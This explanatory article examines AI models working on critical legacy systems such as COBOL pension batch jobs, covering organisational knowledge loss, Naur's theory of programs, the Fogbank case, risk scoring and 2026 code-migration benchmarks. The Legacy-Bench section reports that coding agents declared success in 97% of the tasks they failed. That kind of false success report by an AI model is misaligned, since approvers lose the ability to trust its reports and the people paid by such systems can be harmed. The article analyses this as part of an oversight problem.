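# When AI understands critical legacy systems better than their operators do

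## What are critical legacy systems, and what does it mean for AI to understand them better?

A legacy system is old software or control equipment that an organisation still uses but finds hard to change, because its technology, its documentation or its experts are disappearing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, defines legacy systems more simply as "outdated or obsolete" in its testimony *Information Technology* (2023). A system is critical if its failure would interrupt an essential service, cause large financial loss or endanger people. Many systems are both legacy and critical, and GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) describes some at agencies responsible for tax processing, health care, infrastructure and national security, the oldest of which is 60 years old.

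The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it, including its maintenance staff. The approver is the person who authorises changes for live use. Traditionally, the approver could rely on colleagues who knew the system. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can now read old programs, explain them and propose changes, sometimes where no such colleagues remain.

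### Administrative software

COBOL, a programming language for business data that dates from 1959, is still used for much of the world's administrative work. Caballar and Stryker (2025), in IBM's explainer *What is COBOL modernization?*, give an estimate of 250 billion lines in use. OpenAI, in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, reports that more than 40% of online banking systems run on COBOL, citing IBM. Both figures deserve some caution because IBM sells the mainframes (large central computers for high-volume record processing) that much COBOL runs on.

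A lot of this software runs as batch jobs, which process large sets of records in scheduled runs with nobody at a screen. IBM's *Mainframes working after hours* gives customer billing as an example and mentions jobs that process millions of records. A separate script in job control language (JCL) specifies the files and other resources the job needs. According to IBM, typical uses include payroll, claims processing and settlement, and people intervene only when a job ends with an error. A run that finishes normally but pays everyone the wrong amount would therefore not, by itself, prompt anyone to check.

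In an invented example, a pension fund runs a monthly batch job that makes 5 million payments. The job reads a fixed-width file, which has no labels or separators, so each field is identified only by its position. Bytes 1 to 9 hold the member number, bytes 10 to 13 hold the monthly amount, and so on. The layout is defined in a copybook, a shared data definition that programmers include in every program that uses the file.

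The amounts are in packed decimal, a format that fits two digits into each byte and reserves the last half-byte for the sign. IBM's *Binary and Hexadecimal Formats* gives the capacity of a field of *w* bytes as 2*w* − 1 digits, so four bytes hold seven. For a pension of £1,234.56, the file contains the digits 0123456 and a plus sign, but no decimal point. The copybook specifies where the decimal point goes. A program whose copybook assumed three decimal places would read the same four bytes as £123.456 without raising an error.

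COBOL programmers call a named block of statements a paragraph. The paragraph that applies this year's 2.5% increase looks like this:

```
APPLY-INCREASE.
    EVALUATE TRUE
        WHEN SCHEME-CODE = 47
            MOVE OLD-AMOUNT TO NEW-AMOUNT
        WHEN START-DATE < 19910401
            COMPUTE NEW-AMOUNT = OLD-AMOUNT + (PART-B * 0.025)
        WHEN OTHER
            COMPUTE NEW-AMOUNT ROUNDED = OLD-AMOUNT * 1.025
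    END-EVALUATE.
```

Most members get 2.5% more, rounded to the nearest penny. Members of scheme 47 get nothing extra. Members whose pension began before 1 April 1991 get the increase only on a portion called PART-B. The line of code that calculates it lacks the word ROUNDED, so COBOL cuts off any fraction of a penny instead of rounding it. With the word added, about half of these members would receive one penny more a month. Nobody on the fund's staff knows why any of these special cases exists.

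### Industrial control and scientific code

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches motors, valves and other machinery in a continuous cycle. Engineers often program it in Structured Text, a language in the international standard IEC 61131-3. Little of this code is public because, according to *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025), manufacturers treat control logic as a trade secret, regulations restrict sharing, and operators of security-critical infrastructure forbid AI tools that depend on the cloud. Models therefore have far less of it to learn from than they have of, say, Python. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) also points out that an uncontrolled action by a model on live hardware can damage equipment and stop production.

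Old scientific code in Fortran, a language IBM created in 1957, usually calculates numbers that people act on rather than controlling equipment directly. GCN (2023), a US publication on government technology, lists weather forecasting, climate science and nuclear security among Fortran's uses, and OpenAI adds the safety analysis of nuclear reactors. GCN also reports on a Los Alamos study of what could go wrong if nuclear security work relied on Fortran for another 15 years. O'Malley, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that such code survives because teams spent years or decades developing it and do not want to throw it away, and because translating it by hand is slow and dull. O'Malley is trying to get language models to translate it.

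### Three kinds of understanding

For an operator, an AI understands a system better than the staff do if it can work out more about the system than they can without it. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. The difference between what the model and the staff can work out is the knowledge gap, and its size depends heavily on which of three types of question is asked: what the code does, how a change would spread through the system, or why a rule exists.

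If a member's start date is missing and the file holds zeros in its place, the program treats the pension as pre-1991, because zero is less than 19910401, and applies the increase to PART-B alone. Perhaps nobody intended this. But a patient reader, human or machine, can find it, because what the computer does depends only on the program, its settings and its data.

Analysts were also recovering behaviour from code long before language models. *CoSTAR* (2026), a paper on summarising COBOL, lists what established analysis methods already extract: which program calls which, how data flows, what the data fields are, and business rules. Language models add descriptions in ordinary prose, and produce them fast enough to make it feasible to ask about every paragraph of code in the system. However, a "business rule" extracted from code is the rule as somebody programmed it. An analyst can find the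 rule "Scheme 47 gets no increase" without learning the reason for it.

How a change would spread depends on everything around the paragraph. If someone widens NEW-AMOUNT from seven digits to nine to make room for larger pensions, the packed decimal field grows from four bytes to five, and every later field in the record moves along by one byte. A program that still uses the old copybook will start reading the member's bank account number one byte too early. If the job fails after 3 million payments, it also has to resume from a checkpoint, because starting again from the top could pay those members twice. A careless rewrite can break that ability even if it leaves the arithmetic unchanged. COBOL practitioners in *COBOL-Coder* (2026) said a model would have to handle restarting from checkpoints, copybooks, shared data layouts, JCL and the dependencies between programs before they would use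 it routinely in production.

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), which promotes the company's own coding tool, claims that AI finds couplings through shared files and databases that "don't show up in static analysis", meaning analysis of the code without running it. That probably overstates the difference, since older tools also trace data flow. Both approaches rely on evidence in files the operator has. The exceptions occur where the system connects to something outside it. If the pension fund sends its payment file to a bank, the fund's archive does not contain the bank's program. It also does not contain the spreadsheet into which someone in accounts pastes the monthly totals.

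Even complete, legible code may not explain why a rule exists. The two lines of COBOL that withhold the increase from scheme 47 could be there for either of two reasons. Perhaps a contract from the 1980s fixed those pensions for life in exchange for a higher starting amount, in which case removing the lines would overpay the members. Or perhaps a programmer suspended the increase for a few months during a legal dispute and nobody ever switched it back on, in which case keeping the lines underpays people who are owed money. Even a skilled reader of the code couldn't tell which happened, because the evidence would be in a contract or a court file.

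Research on newer software suggests how scattered such reasons are even under good conditions. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced where developers had written down their reasons for 63 changes to five open-source Java projects. The short message attached to a change mostly gave its goal. The need behind the change and the alternatives developers had rejected tended to be in problem reports and discussions of the proposed change, and no single type of document held everything. One message was just "Dropping ALPN support" (a feature for negotiating network protocols); the reason, a fault in Android that could crash programs, was in a code comment and two problem reports. The study selected changes likely to have a recoverable reason, from projects that keep public records of their discussions, and a batch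 job from 1991 will rarely have comparable records.

Sometimes the reason is a piece of machinery. Kersting and Benndorf built an AI assistant for a small plant that sorts coloured metal discs on a conveyor belt. They gave the model the list of signals, the device labels and the existing programs, but they also had to explain where the disc magazines were, what a sensor reading meant, which way the belt ran and in what order the pushers stood along it. Pneumatic cylinders push the chrome and red discs off the belt, while the black discs fall into their box at the end, which a list of signals doesn't show. This is one demonstration plant, and the paper has no measured comparison yet, but a power station would probably be no easier to infer from its labels.

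A model can still sometimes find the reasons. One that has read a lot of pension law may recognise 1 April 1991 as the date a regulation took effect, and its guess could well be better than that of anyone on staff. It can also search any records that survive. The tool that Sun and colleagues built found 93.2% of the sentences that gave reasons, although only about half of the sentences it picked out actually did so. But when the record is missing, as it often is, the model cannot confirm its guess. OpenAI itself describes legacy systems in which important business rules survive only in the code, which leaves no way to check whether those rules are still right.

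### The oversight problem

At the pension fund, a model proposes a shorter, clearer version of the paragraph. According to the model's summary, every member's payment stays the same. The difficulty for the fund builds up in four steps.

1. The fund is responsible. If 300,000 pensioners get the wrong amount in May, the fund has to explain it and put it right, whoever or whatever wrote the code.
2. The model can work out more about the code than anyone on the staff can.
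3. The model uses that advantage to propose a change.
4. The approver must say yes or no, and cannot judge the proposal from their own knowledge.

Even if the answer is no every time, somebody will have to edit the paragraph next year when the rate of increase changes. The summary is little help in deciding, because the same model wrote both it and the rewrite. A second model could check the first, but *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) explains why this check is weaker than it sounds for COBOL. There is often no trustworthy documentation to compare a summary with, the judging model may have its own blind spots, and nobody can calibrate its judgments without known right answers.

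The companies that sell these models do recommend human checking. 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026), a French news report, relays OpenAI's warning that experts still need to review production software against business rules and system dependencies, even with a model that scored 97.9% in OpenAI's own test of COBOL conversion. Anthropic relies on the customer's COBOL engineers to supply the regulatory and operational understanding and to decide whether the tests are sufficient. This is sensible advice for an operator that has such engineers, but Anthropic writes on the same page that the developers who built these systems retired years ago and took their knowledge with them. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes a Croatian public IT provider that used IBM's tool to document batch jobs from the early 1990s. The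 jobs had little or no documentation, but the provider still had institutional knowledge, and IBM reports 100% accuracy, as verified by the provider. The pension fund has nobody who could check the AI's account of the special cases in this way.

Operators that outsource have been in a similar position for decades, because a contractor's engineers often know the code far better than the client's manager who signs off their work. But the manager can usually question someone who worked on the system and may remember the dispute over scheme 47, or who knows whom to ask about it. A second contractor can question that person too, and an engineer who bluffs risks a reputation and perhaps a contract. A model will answer more questions than any contractor would tolerate, at any hour, which is a real advantage for questions about behaviour and spread. However, it has no memory of the dispute and bears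 none of the loss if its answer is wrong. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks when the contractor's experts have also retired and their successors pass the client's questions on to the same model.

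## How do organisations lose the knowledge of systems they still run?

Somebody at the pension fund must once have known why scheme 47 gets no increase, because somebody wrote those two lines. An operator can lose such knowledge over decades without making any obviously bad decision, while the payments still go out on time. The loss usually starts when people leave, and what happens afterwards makes it harder to repair.

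### From retirement to lost practice

When an organisation hires many people within a short period, many of them also leave at around the same time. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, most of the world's nuclear plants date from the 1970s and 1980s and the industry grew little afterwards, so their staff are older than those at other large industrial sites. Many owners are considering running these plants for much longer, which would mean replacing a large part of their experienced workforce in a fairly short period.

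The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)'s *Knowledge Retention* describes the same problem at the largest public power company in the US, which thought it might lose 30–40% of its workforce within five years. Many of those who might leave had built the plants they ran, and earlier downsizing had left fewer understudies to learn from them. TVA lost 6,701 employees and hired 4,723 in roughly the eight years after February 1998, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006).

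In the US Government Accountability Office's podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, a director at the agency, says old federal systems cost more to maintain partly because the staff who knew how to maintain them have retired or left. David DeLong's book *Lost Knowledge* (2004) treats the ageing workforce as a threat to organisations in general. The loss is hard to notice in software because a program can run for years without any sign of trouble after the last person who understood it has left.

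Documentation stops matching the code because updating the code is more urgent. Suppose that in April 1991 the fund's programmers had a week to add the rule for pensions that began before that month. The payments had to be right by Friday, so they changed the code first and never got around to updating the manual. The next programmer to look up the increase finds that the manual is wrong about one group of members, so they trust it less and have less reason to update it. After a few years of this, the code is the only reliable description of what the job does.

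Patches then pile up, because programmers who don't know a program well tend to change it wherever the change looks least likely to break something, which often means adding another exception. Perhaps the pension job already reads a table of scheme rules when it starts. A programmer who didn't know that would have exempted scheme 47 by writing a new WHEN clause instead of adding a row to the table. Both changes produce the same payments for scheme 47, but after thirty years of extra WHEN clauses, nobody can tell which cases belong to the original design and which were emergency fixes.

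Outsourcing moves expertise out of the organisation. If the fund hands maintenance to a contractor, its programmers go to the contractor or find other work, and the people who stay work with invoices and service reports instead of code. The contractor has little commercial reason to hand the knowledge back, since the client's dependence helps it win the next contract. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance to the nuclear industry, lists lower costs as a benefit of outsourcing, but advises plants to plan for managing knowledge at every phase and to involve contractors in passing it on. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) of Eskom, South Africa's national power company, has a section on knowledge loss at external suppliers, so Eskom evidently regards the retirement of a supplier's engineer as partly its own problem.

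Finally, people forget what they don't practise. If the pension job last failed mid-run nine years ago, the only person who has ever restarted it from a checkpoint may have left since. The instructions may still exist, but nobody has tested them on the current version. Year-end processing and restoring from backup carry a similar risk. The risk is greater with reliable systems because they give staff so little practice. An AI tool that takes over routine maintenance could also leave staff with too little practice.

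### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up in their heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

Naur called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of the pension job could say which fact about pensions each part of the program corresponds to, which facts the designers chose to ignore, and why each part is the way it is. If Parliament created a new type of pension, the programmer could see which existing feature it most resembled, and therefore where to make the change.

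Naur argued against relying on documentation largely because he thought it couldn't pass on the ability to see how a new demand resembles something a program already handles. Programs have to change as the world does, and a good change depends on noticing such resemblances. Naur thought nobody could write down the criteria for them, any more than for resemblances between human faces or the tastes of wines. Newcomers therefore have to acquire the ability by working closely with people who already have it, much as they would learn a musical instrument.

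The main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice from group A. Several of group B's major proposals still ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but their additions had made it useless.

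Naur's other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation and guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's team could easily solve.

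Naur considers a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. The pension job meets this definition, although it makes 5 million payments a month.

The evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. Naur drew on personal experience and on reports from people who had worked on the projects, with no comparison group. The compiler's documentation also covered the neglected facilities at length, so group B had the information but failed to use it. Documents often fail this way in practice, but that doesn't show that the knowledge was impossible to write down.

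The comparison with faces is also less convincing now. Computers now learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing out the criteria, and language models learn resemblances between pieces of code in a broadly similar way. Naur may have been right that no set of rules could express a programmer's theory, but it doesn't follow that only a human can do what the theory makes possible.

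Naur's claim holds up best for the reasons behind a program, which the code does not record, such as the reason for scheme 47's missing increase. Naur first says that rebuilding the theory of a dead program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but later in the same discussion he describes revival as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. The weaker claim seems right. Newcomers can build a theory of the pension job, possibly a good one, but with nobody left from the original team they can't check whether it is the same theory.

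Naur preferred to throw the old code away and let a new team solve the problem from scratch. That suits a compiler, because the definition of the language sets out what the compiler has to do, but the pension fund has no equivalent definition. A team that started again from the pension regulations would probably leave out scheme 47's exemption, which may exist only in the code.

### Fogbank and the limits of asking the experts

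A programmer's theory, in Naur's sense, is largely tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot fully state. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition, which contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy in documents and computer files.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and starting again would partly resemble inventing them from scratch. In a summary for The Independent, they describe how badly physicists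 underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them on engineering tasks the physicists had not expected to be hard.

A close example involves Fogbank, a classified material in the US W76 warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed new Fogbank for a W76 refurbishment programme it began in 2000. In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make it. NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

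NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise on the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop an easier substitute material. The new plant started about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant for a while, and it dropped the substitute partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned NNSA against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

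GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, but not all of it can be attributed to lost knowledge. The total includes $23 million for the substitute material and $24 million to keep a separate assembly plant on standby. Part of the delay came from an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules.

NNSA rejected GAO's description. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied ever losing the recipe and attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of building a new production line for a complex material, though it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. NNSA had an obvious interest in the milder account, but the two accounts agree on most of the facts. Even an organisation that still has the recipe may need years to make it work again.

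Los Alamos later published a more troubling explanation of the technical failure. The original purification process had left a particular impurity in the material, and a later production step depended on its effects. Nobody had documented this, tested for the impurity or controlled it. The new plant purified the material more thoroughly, which made the product worse. Exit interviews with every expert would not have prevented the failure, because the experts didn't know about the dependency.

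Naur's argument assumes that the original team understood what it had built, but there are reasons to doubt this with old software. The fund's accounts may balance each month only because the line of code for pre-1991 pensions cuts off fractions of a penny, and the programmer who left out ROUNDED may never have realised that the accounts depended on it.

### Scoring people

In 1999, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) began a programme to identify the departures it should worry about. It asks employees when they expect to retire, and their managers rate how hard each person would be to replace. According to the TVA Office of the Inspector General, the programme multiplies a retirement factor from 1 to 5 by a position risk factor from 1 to 5 to get a total attrition factor. A total of 20 or more calls for immediate action.

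The IAEA's 2017 guidance *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* uses nearly the same method and defines each step of both scales. Its attrition factor covers transfers and other departures as well as retirement.

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: knowledge and skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
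| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, with some documentation or limited duplication elsewhere; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year from now | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year from now | Procedural, with up-to-date instructions; less than 1 year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; recruits need little extra training |

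Suppose the pension fund still had one programmer who remembered the dispute over scheme 47 and who planned to retire next spring. Under the IAEA's guidance, the attrition factor would be 5 because the retirement is so close. The position factor would also be 5 because the knowledge is critical, nobody has written it down and nobody could take over. Multiplying the two gives 25. A total from 20 to 25 requires a dated plan for replacing the person and retaining the knowledge, with training or shadowing for a successor.

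Suppose a second programmer is the only person who understands the payment file sent to the bank, and expects to leave in the fourth calendar year from now. The total is 3 × 5 = 15, so the fund only has to look ahead to how it will fill the post. But a successor to somebody with a position factor of 5 needs three to five years of training and experience. If the fund waits until the total reaches 20, the programmer will be at most about three years from leaving, and it may be too late to train a successor fully.

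The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, regardless of when they are expected to leave. TVA's experience supports that advice. More than 80% of its employees had volunteered a retirement date, and TVA assumed the rest would retire at 56, but 64% of those who retired in the 2005 fiscal year left before their reported or projected date.

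After the scoring, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) holds interviews to ask what the company would miss most, how to do particular tasks, whom to contact and what tends to go wrong. TVA gives three examples. Byron, a steamfitter foreman, could judge the corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it in a certain spot with a certain wrench and listening. TVA asked Byron to coach other employees and filmed several of the tests. Donna was the expert on some critical reports that TVA prepares only once a year, but had kept detailed files and checklists and only needed to explain them to a successor. Plant managers worried most about Ron, a systems engineer, until they found two or three other engineers who knew each of Ron's systems nearly as well.

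The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as having unique knowledge, and Ron's case illustrates this error. TVA's human resources staff concluded that less knowledge was at risk than they had thought, and that the greatest risk was in specialised technical posts and problem-solving strategies. This is moderately good news for utilities, but it may not apply to a batch job with one remaining maintainer.

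Even TVA, which other organisations regarded as a model, followed through unevenly. It had assessed 2,600 employees by April 2005, and a year later its planning system listed 41 high-priority positions. Eighteen of these were outside the nuclear division, and for those the business units had given human resources no data on whether anyone was retaining the knowledge. Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise* (2009) cites surveys by Jay Liebowitz and other researchers in which 80% of organisations had no formal strategy for retaining knowledge.

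### Scoring code and systems

Software researchers have a cruder measure, the truck factor, which is the smallest number of developers whose sudden departure would leave a project without enough people who know the code. The name comes from imagining those developers being hit by a truck. Avelino, Passos and colleagues estimated the truck factor for the 133 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016).

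Their program uses change history to work out who wrote each file. A developer gains credit for creating and changing the file, and loses some when other people change it. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and stops when more than half the files have no author left. If one programmer is the sole author of 40 of the pension fund's 100 programs and another of 25, losing the first leaves 40 programs without an author. Losing both leaves 65, which is more than half, so the truck factor is 2.

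In 65% of the projects the truck factor was 2 or less. An earlier version of the study, *What is the Truck Factor of popular GitHub applications?*, had found this for 74% of projects (1 for 46% and 2 for 28%), so the result depends noticeably on the details of the method. Avelino and colleagues also surveyed developers from 67 of the projects. In 84% of the valid answers the developers at least partly agreed about who the main authors were, but only 53% were positive or partly positive about the truck factor itself. The method seems better at identifying who wrote the code than at identifying whom the project can't do without.

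It would probably do worse on a system from 1991. When an operator moves its old COBOL into a modern version-control system all at once, the history may list whoever did the import as the creator of every program. Where the original history survives, many of the programmers listed in it will have retired.

For its July 2025 review, GAO asked each of 24 federal agencies to name the three legacy systems it most needed to modernise, and received 69 in total. It gave each system points on 16 attributes, including age, programming languages, vendor support, security risk and operating cost, and selected the 11 with the highest totals. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, seven have known security vulnerabilities, and four run on hardware or software that is no longer supported. The two Treasury systems among them use COBOL and assembly language, which is close to the processor's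 own instructions, and GAO notes that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support them.

Replacement is slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the 10 systems GAO flagged in 2019. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no completion date for the last. Four of the 2019 systems are also among the 11. Only three of the 11 have complete modernisation plans, and the systems at the Departments of Defense and Energy have none. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring such plans, but Congress had passed no legislation to do so by February 2026. More of the people who understand these systems will presumably leave before the replacements arrive.

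### What the scores leave out

The individual scores measure the risk of losing knowledge, so they don't count knowledge that is already lost. In the actual pension fund, nobody knows why the special cases exist, and managers therefore have no grounds to give anyone a 5 for that knowledge. A fund with one ageing expert would be better off, but it would score 25 and look much worse.

The IAEA has a separate method for whole departments that can catch some of this. Managers list the competences a unit needs and mark which employees have each one. In the IAEA's example, a unit needs three people for instrumentation and control and has none. But each mark is a manager's opinion about a field as broad as turbines or licensing, whereas the fund's difficulty is with a few lines in one paragraph. The truck factor has a similar weakness, because ten programmers who have each edited the pension job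 could give it a reassuring score even if none of them could explain it.

The attributes GAO names describe the technology and its costs, and an old programming language is at best a rough sign of how little the staff know about the system. TVA and the IAEA recommend interviews, but mainly with the person about to leave. Whether a successor can explain the system afterwards does not affect the score.

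Operators could test this with little effort. The fund could pick twenty members, including one from scheme 47, one whose pension began in 1990 and one with zeros for a start date. Each maintenance programmer would predict these members' payments for next month and explain the predictions, and the fund would compare the predictions with what the job pays. It could also ask the programmers to restart a failed run on a copy of the system. But it could not check their explanations of why the special cases exist.

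## How well can current models change and translate legacy code?

Researchers test AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose right answers the testers already know. For legacy code, the task is usually to fix a fault, add a feature or translate a program into a newer language. Scores rose fast during 2026, but their meaning for an operator depends a lot on what each benchmark measures.

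### Early tests and COBOL-specific models

In 2024, *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* introduced COBOLEval, apparently the first public benchmark of how well language models write COBOL. It has 146 exercises converted from a well-known set in Python, with about six tests each, and an answer counts only if it passes all the tests. Models of that period had been trained on little COBOL, and much of what they wrote would not compile into a working program. The article also presented mAInframer-1, a set of models with extra training on COBOL.

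Extra training of this kind may matter less now. On Kalmantic's LegacyCodeBench, a set of 200 real COBOL programs, two specialised COBOL tools scored 92% and 88%, while the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o scored 90% and 86%. Much stronger general models have since replaced both. However, LegacyCodeBench appears to grade descriptions of programs, and a model can describe a program well and still be bad at changing it. Descriptions can also have large gaps. When TechChannel had an AI agent extract the rules from Medicare payment programs, the agent produced none for the main payment paragraph in any of three runs.

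### Legacy-Bench, April 2026

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes a benchmark made by Factory, a company that sells coding agents. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs and try again without a person directing each step. The benchmark has hundreds of tasks in six language families, with 46% in COBOL and 32% in Java 7, an old version of Java. For each task, the agent gets written instructions and a set of files and data in an isolated environment, and hidden tests then check its work.

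One COBOL task involves calculating what railways owe for using freight cars. The agent has to repair four modules, write a fifth, and apply an industry circular about who was responsible for a car at each of 24 hourly positions. It also has to produce three output files with records of exactly 52 or 44 bytes, and one wrong byte can make a file unusable to the next program.

Factory tested 12 combinations of model and agent, with one attempt at each task, and pass rates ranged from 16.9% to 42.5%. The same models scored above 70% on two popular benchmarks that use modern code. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best overall result but passed only 34.8% of the COBOL tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 18.1%. Both passed 54.2% of the Java 7 tasks. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

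Tchourakov and colleagues attribute much of this to the feedback the agent gets. A Java program that goes wrong often stops with an error message that points to the place in the code, so the agent can adjust and try again. A COBOL program with a badly defined field will often run to the end and print plausible numbers. In one payroll task, the agent's program calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the later totals wrong too, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. The agent saw no sign of the error, so it moved on.

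In 97% of failures, the agent finished as though it had solved the task. If this share also held for the best combination, and it reported success on every task it passed, then out of 100 tasks it would have passed about 43, failed about 57, and reported success on about 98. A report of success would then have been right about 43% of the time, practically the same as the pass rate, so an approver at the pension fund would learn almost nothing from it.

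Agents passed bug-fixing tasks about twice as often as tasks that required new code, and passed new-code tasks about twice as often as translations. Tchourakov and colleagues argue that how hard a translation is depends on the language the agent has to write in, because agents translated Fortran into C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran. But agents rarely succeeded in translating COBOL into Java, Rust or C++. If only the target language mattered, they should have translated COBOL into C++ about as well as they translated Fortran into C++. They probably also had trouble working out exactly what the COBOL did, or reproducing its file formats.

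Factory has a commercial interest in the results. It reports that its own agent, Droid, consistently did better than the model makers' agents when both ran on the same model. The article is also imprecise in places. For example, it describes agents' ability to fix and write COBOL as "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with a COBOL pass rate of 34.8%. Still, a company that sells coding agents has little reason to exaggerate how often they fail, so the low scores are probably about right for models available at the time.

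### OpenAI's evaluations and other results, July to October 2026

By July there was evidence that models could translate at least some individual COBOL programs faithfully. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Lingamneni (2026) compared three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines with AI-generated Java versions. The two versions gave matching results in every accepted test. For the one program that resembled production code, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take, such as the WHEN clauses in the pension job. The tests did not compare the remaining branches, about one in twelve. Three programs are also too few to show how often such translations succeed.

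On 19 October, OpenAI published two of its own evaluations that measure quite different abilities. In MultiLangBench, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages, including COBOL and Fortran. The engine must be compatible with SQLite, a small database program that runs on most phones. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model passed an average of 87.4% of the tests. This is impressive given that, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers and business customers had complained that coding models often struggle in these languages.

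MultiLangBench mostly shows that a model can write a program in an old language when the program's intended behavior is well documented. SQLite's code and documentation are public, and models were almost certainly trained on both. The pension fund's maintainers, by contrast, have a program but no reliable account of what it should do.

OpenAI's COBOL migration test is closer to that situation, because the model must translate an existing program into another language without changing its behaviour. The 97.9% score comes second-hand from 24matins, and its meaning depends on what OpenAI counted. If 97.9% of programs behaved exactly as before, an operator could expect most translations to be right first time. If the score is the average share of tests passed, like the MultiLangBench figure, every program could still contain an error.

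### Vals AI's benchmark

Vals AI, a company that tests other companies' models, shows the difference between those two kinds of score. Its *Code Migration* (2026) requires a model to rewrite a working program in another language so that it behaves identically. The model works offline, and then a grader runs the new version against tests the model has never seen. A separate checker gives zero to any submission that merely wraps the original program, copies reference material or contains the expected answers.

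The benchmark has two parts. The first consists of 30 open-source command-line programs written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++. The model has to translate each program into the other four languages, for a total of 120 translations, and each translation is checked with roughly 100 to 400 tests. In the second part, the model has to translate 10 COBOL codebases into Java. Some are open-source, and Vals AI built others to resemble operational systems, with batch jobs, fixed file formats and data that persists between runs.

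On 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led, passing 69.83% of hidden tests on average across both parts. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra followed with 68.17% and 67.74%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had come second on Legacy-Bench in April, but its February preview version scored 17.31% on this benchmark, about a quarter of what its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored eight months later.

Exact reproduction was much rarer. On the command-line programs, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests in 89 of the 120 translations and at least 65% of them in 78, but it never passed them all. Claude Fable 5 passed every test in six translations. Vals AI describes it as the only model to reproduce any of these programs fully, although that comparison does not mention Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon and may predate their results. Astra still had the higher average score, 67.5% against 60.1% for Fable 5, so an operator choosing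 between them by average score would have picked Astra.

### Why an average pass rate can mislead

If only one of 100 tests of the translated pension job uses a member of scheme 47, a translation that leaves out the exemption but gets everything else right would pass the other 99. The fund would then overpay every member of scheme 47 every month. Tchourakov and colleagues found that this sort of omission was among the most common failures, with agents handling the usual cases and missing the rare ones.

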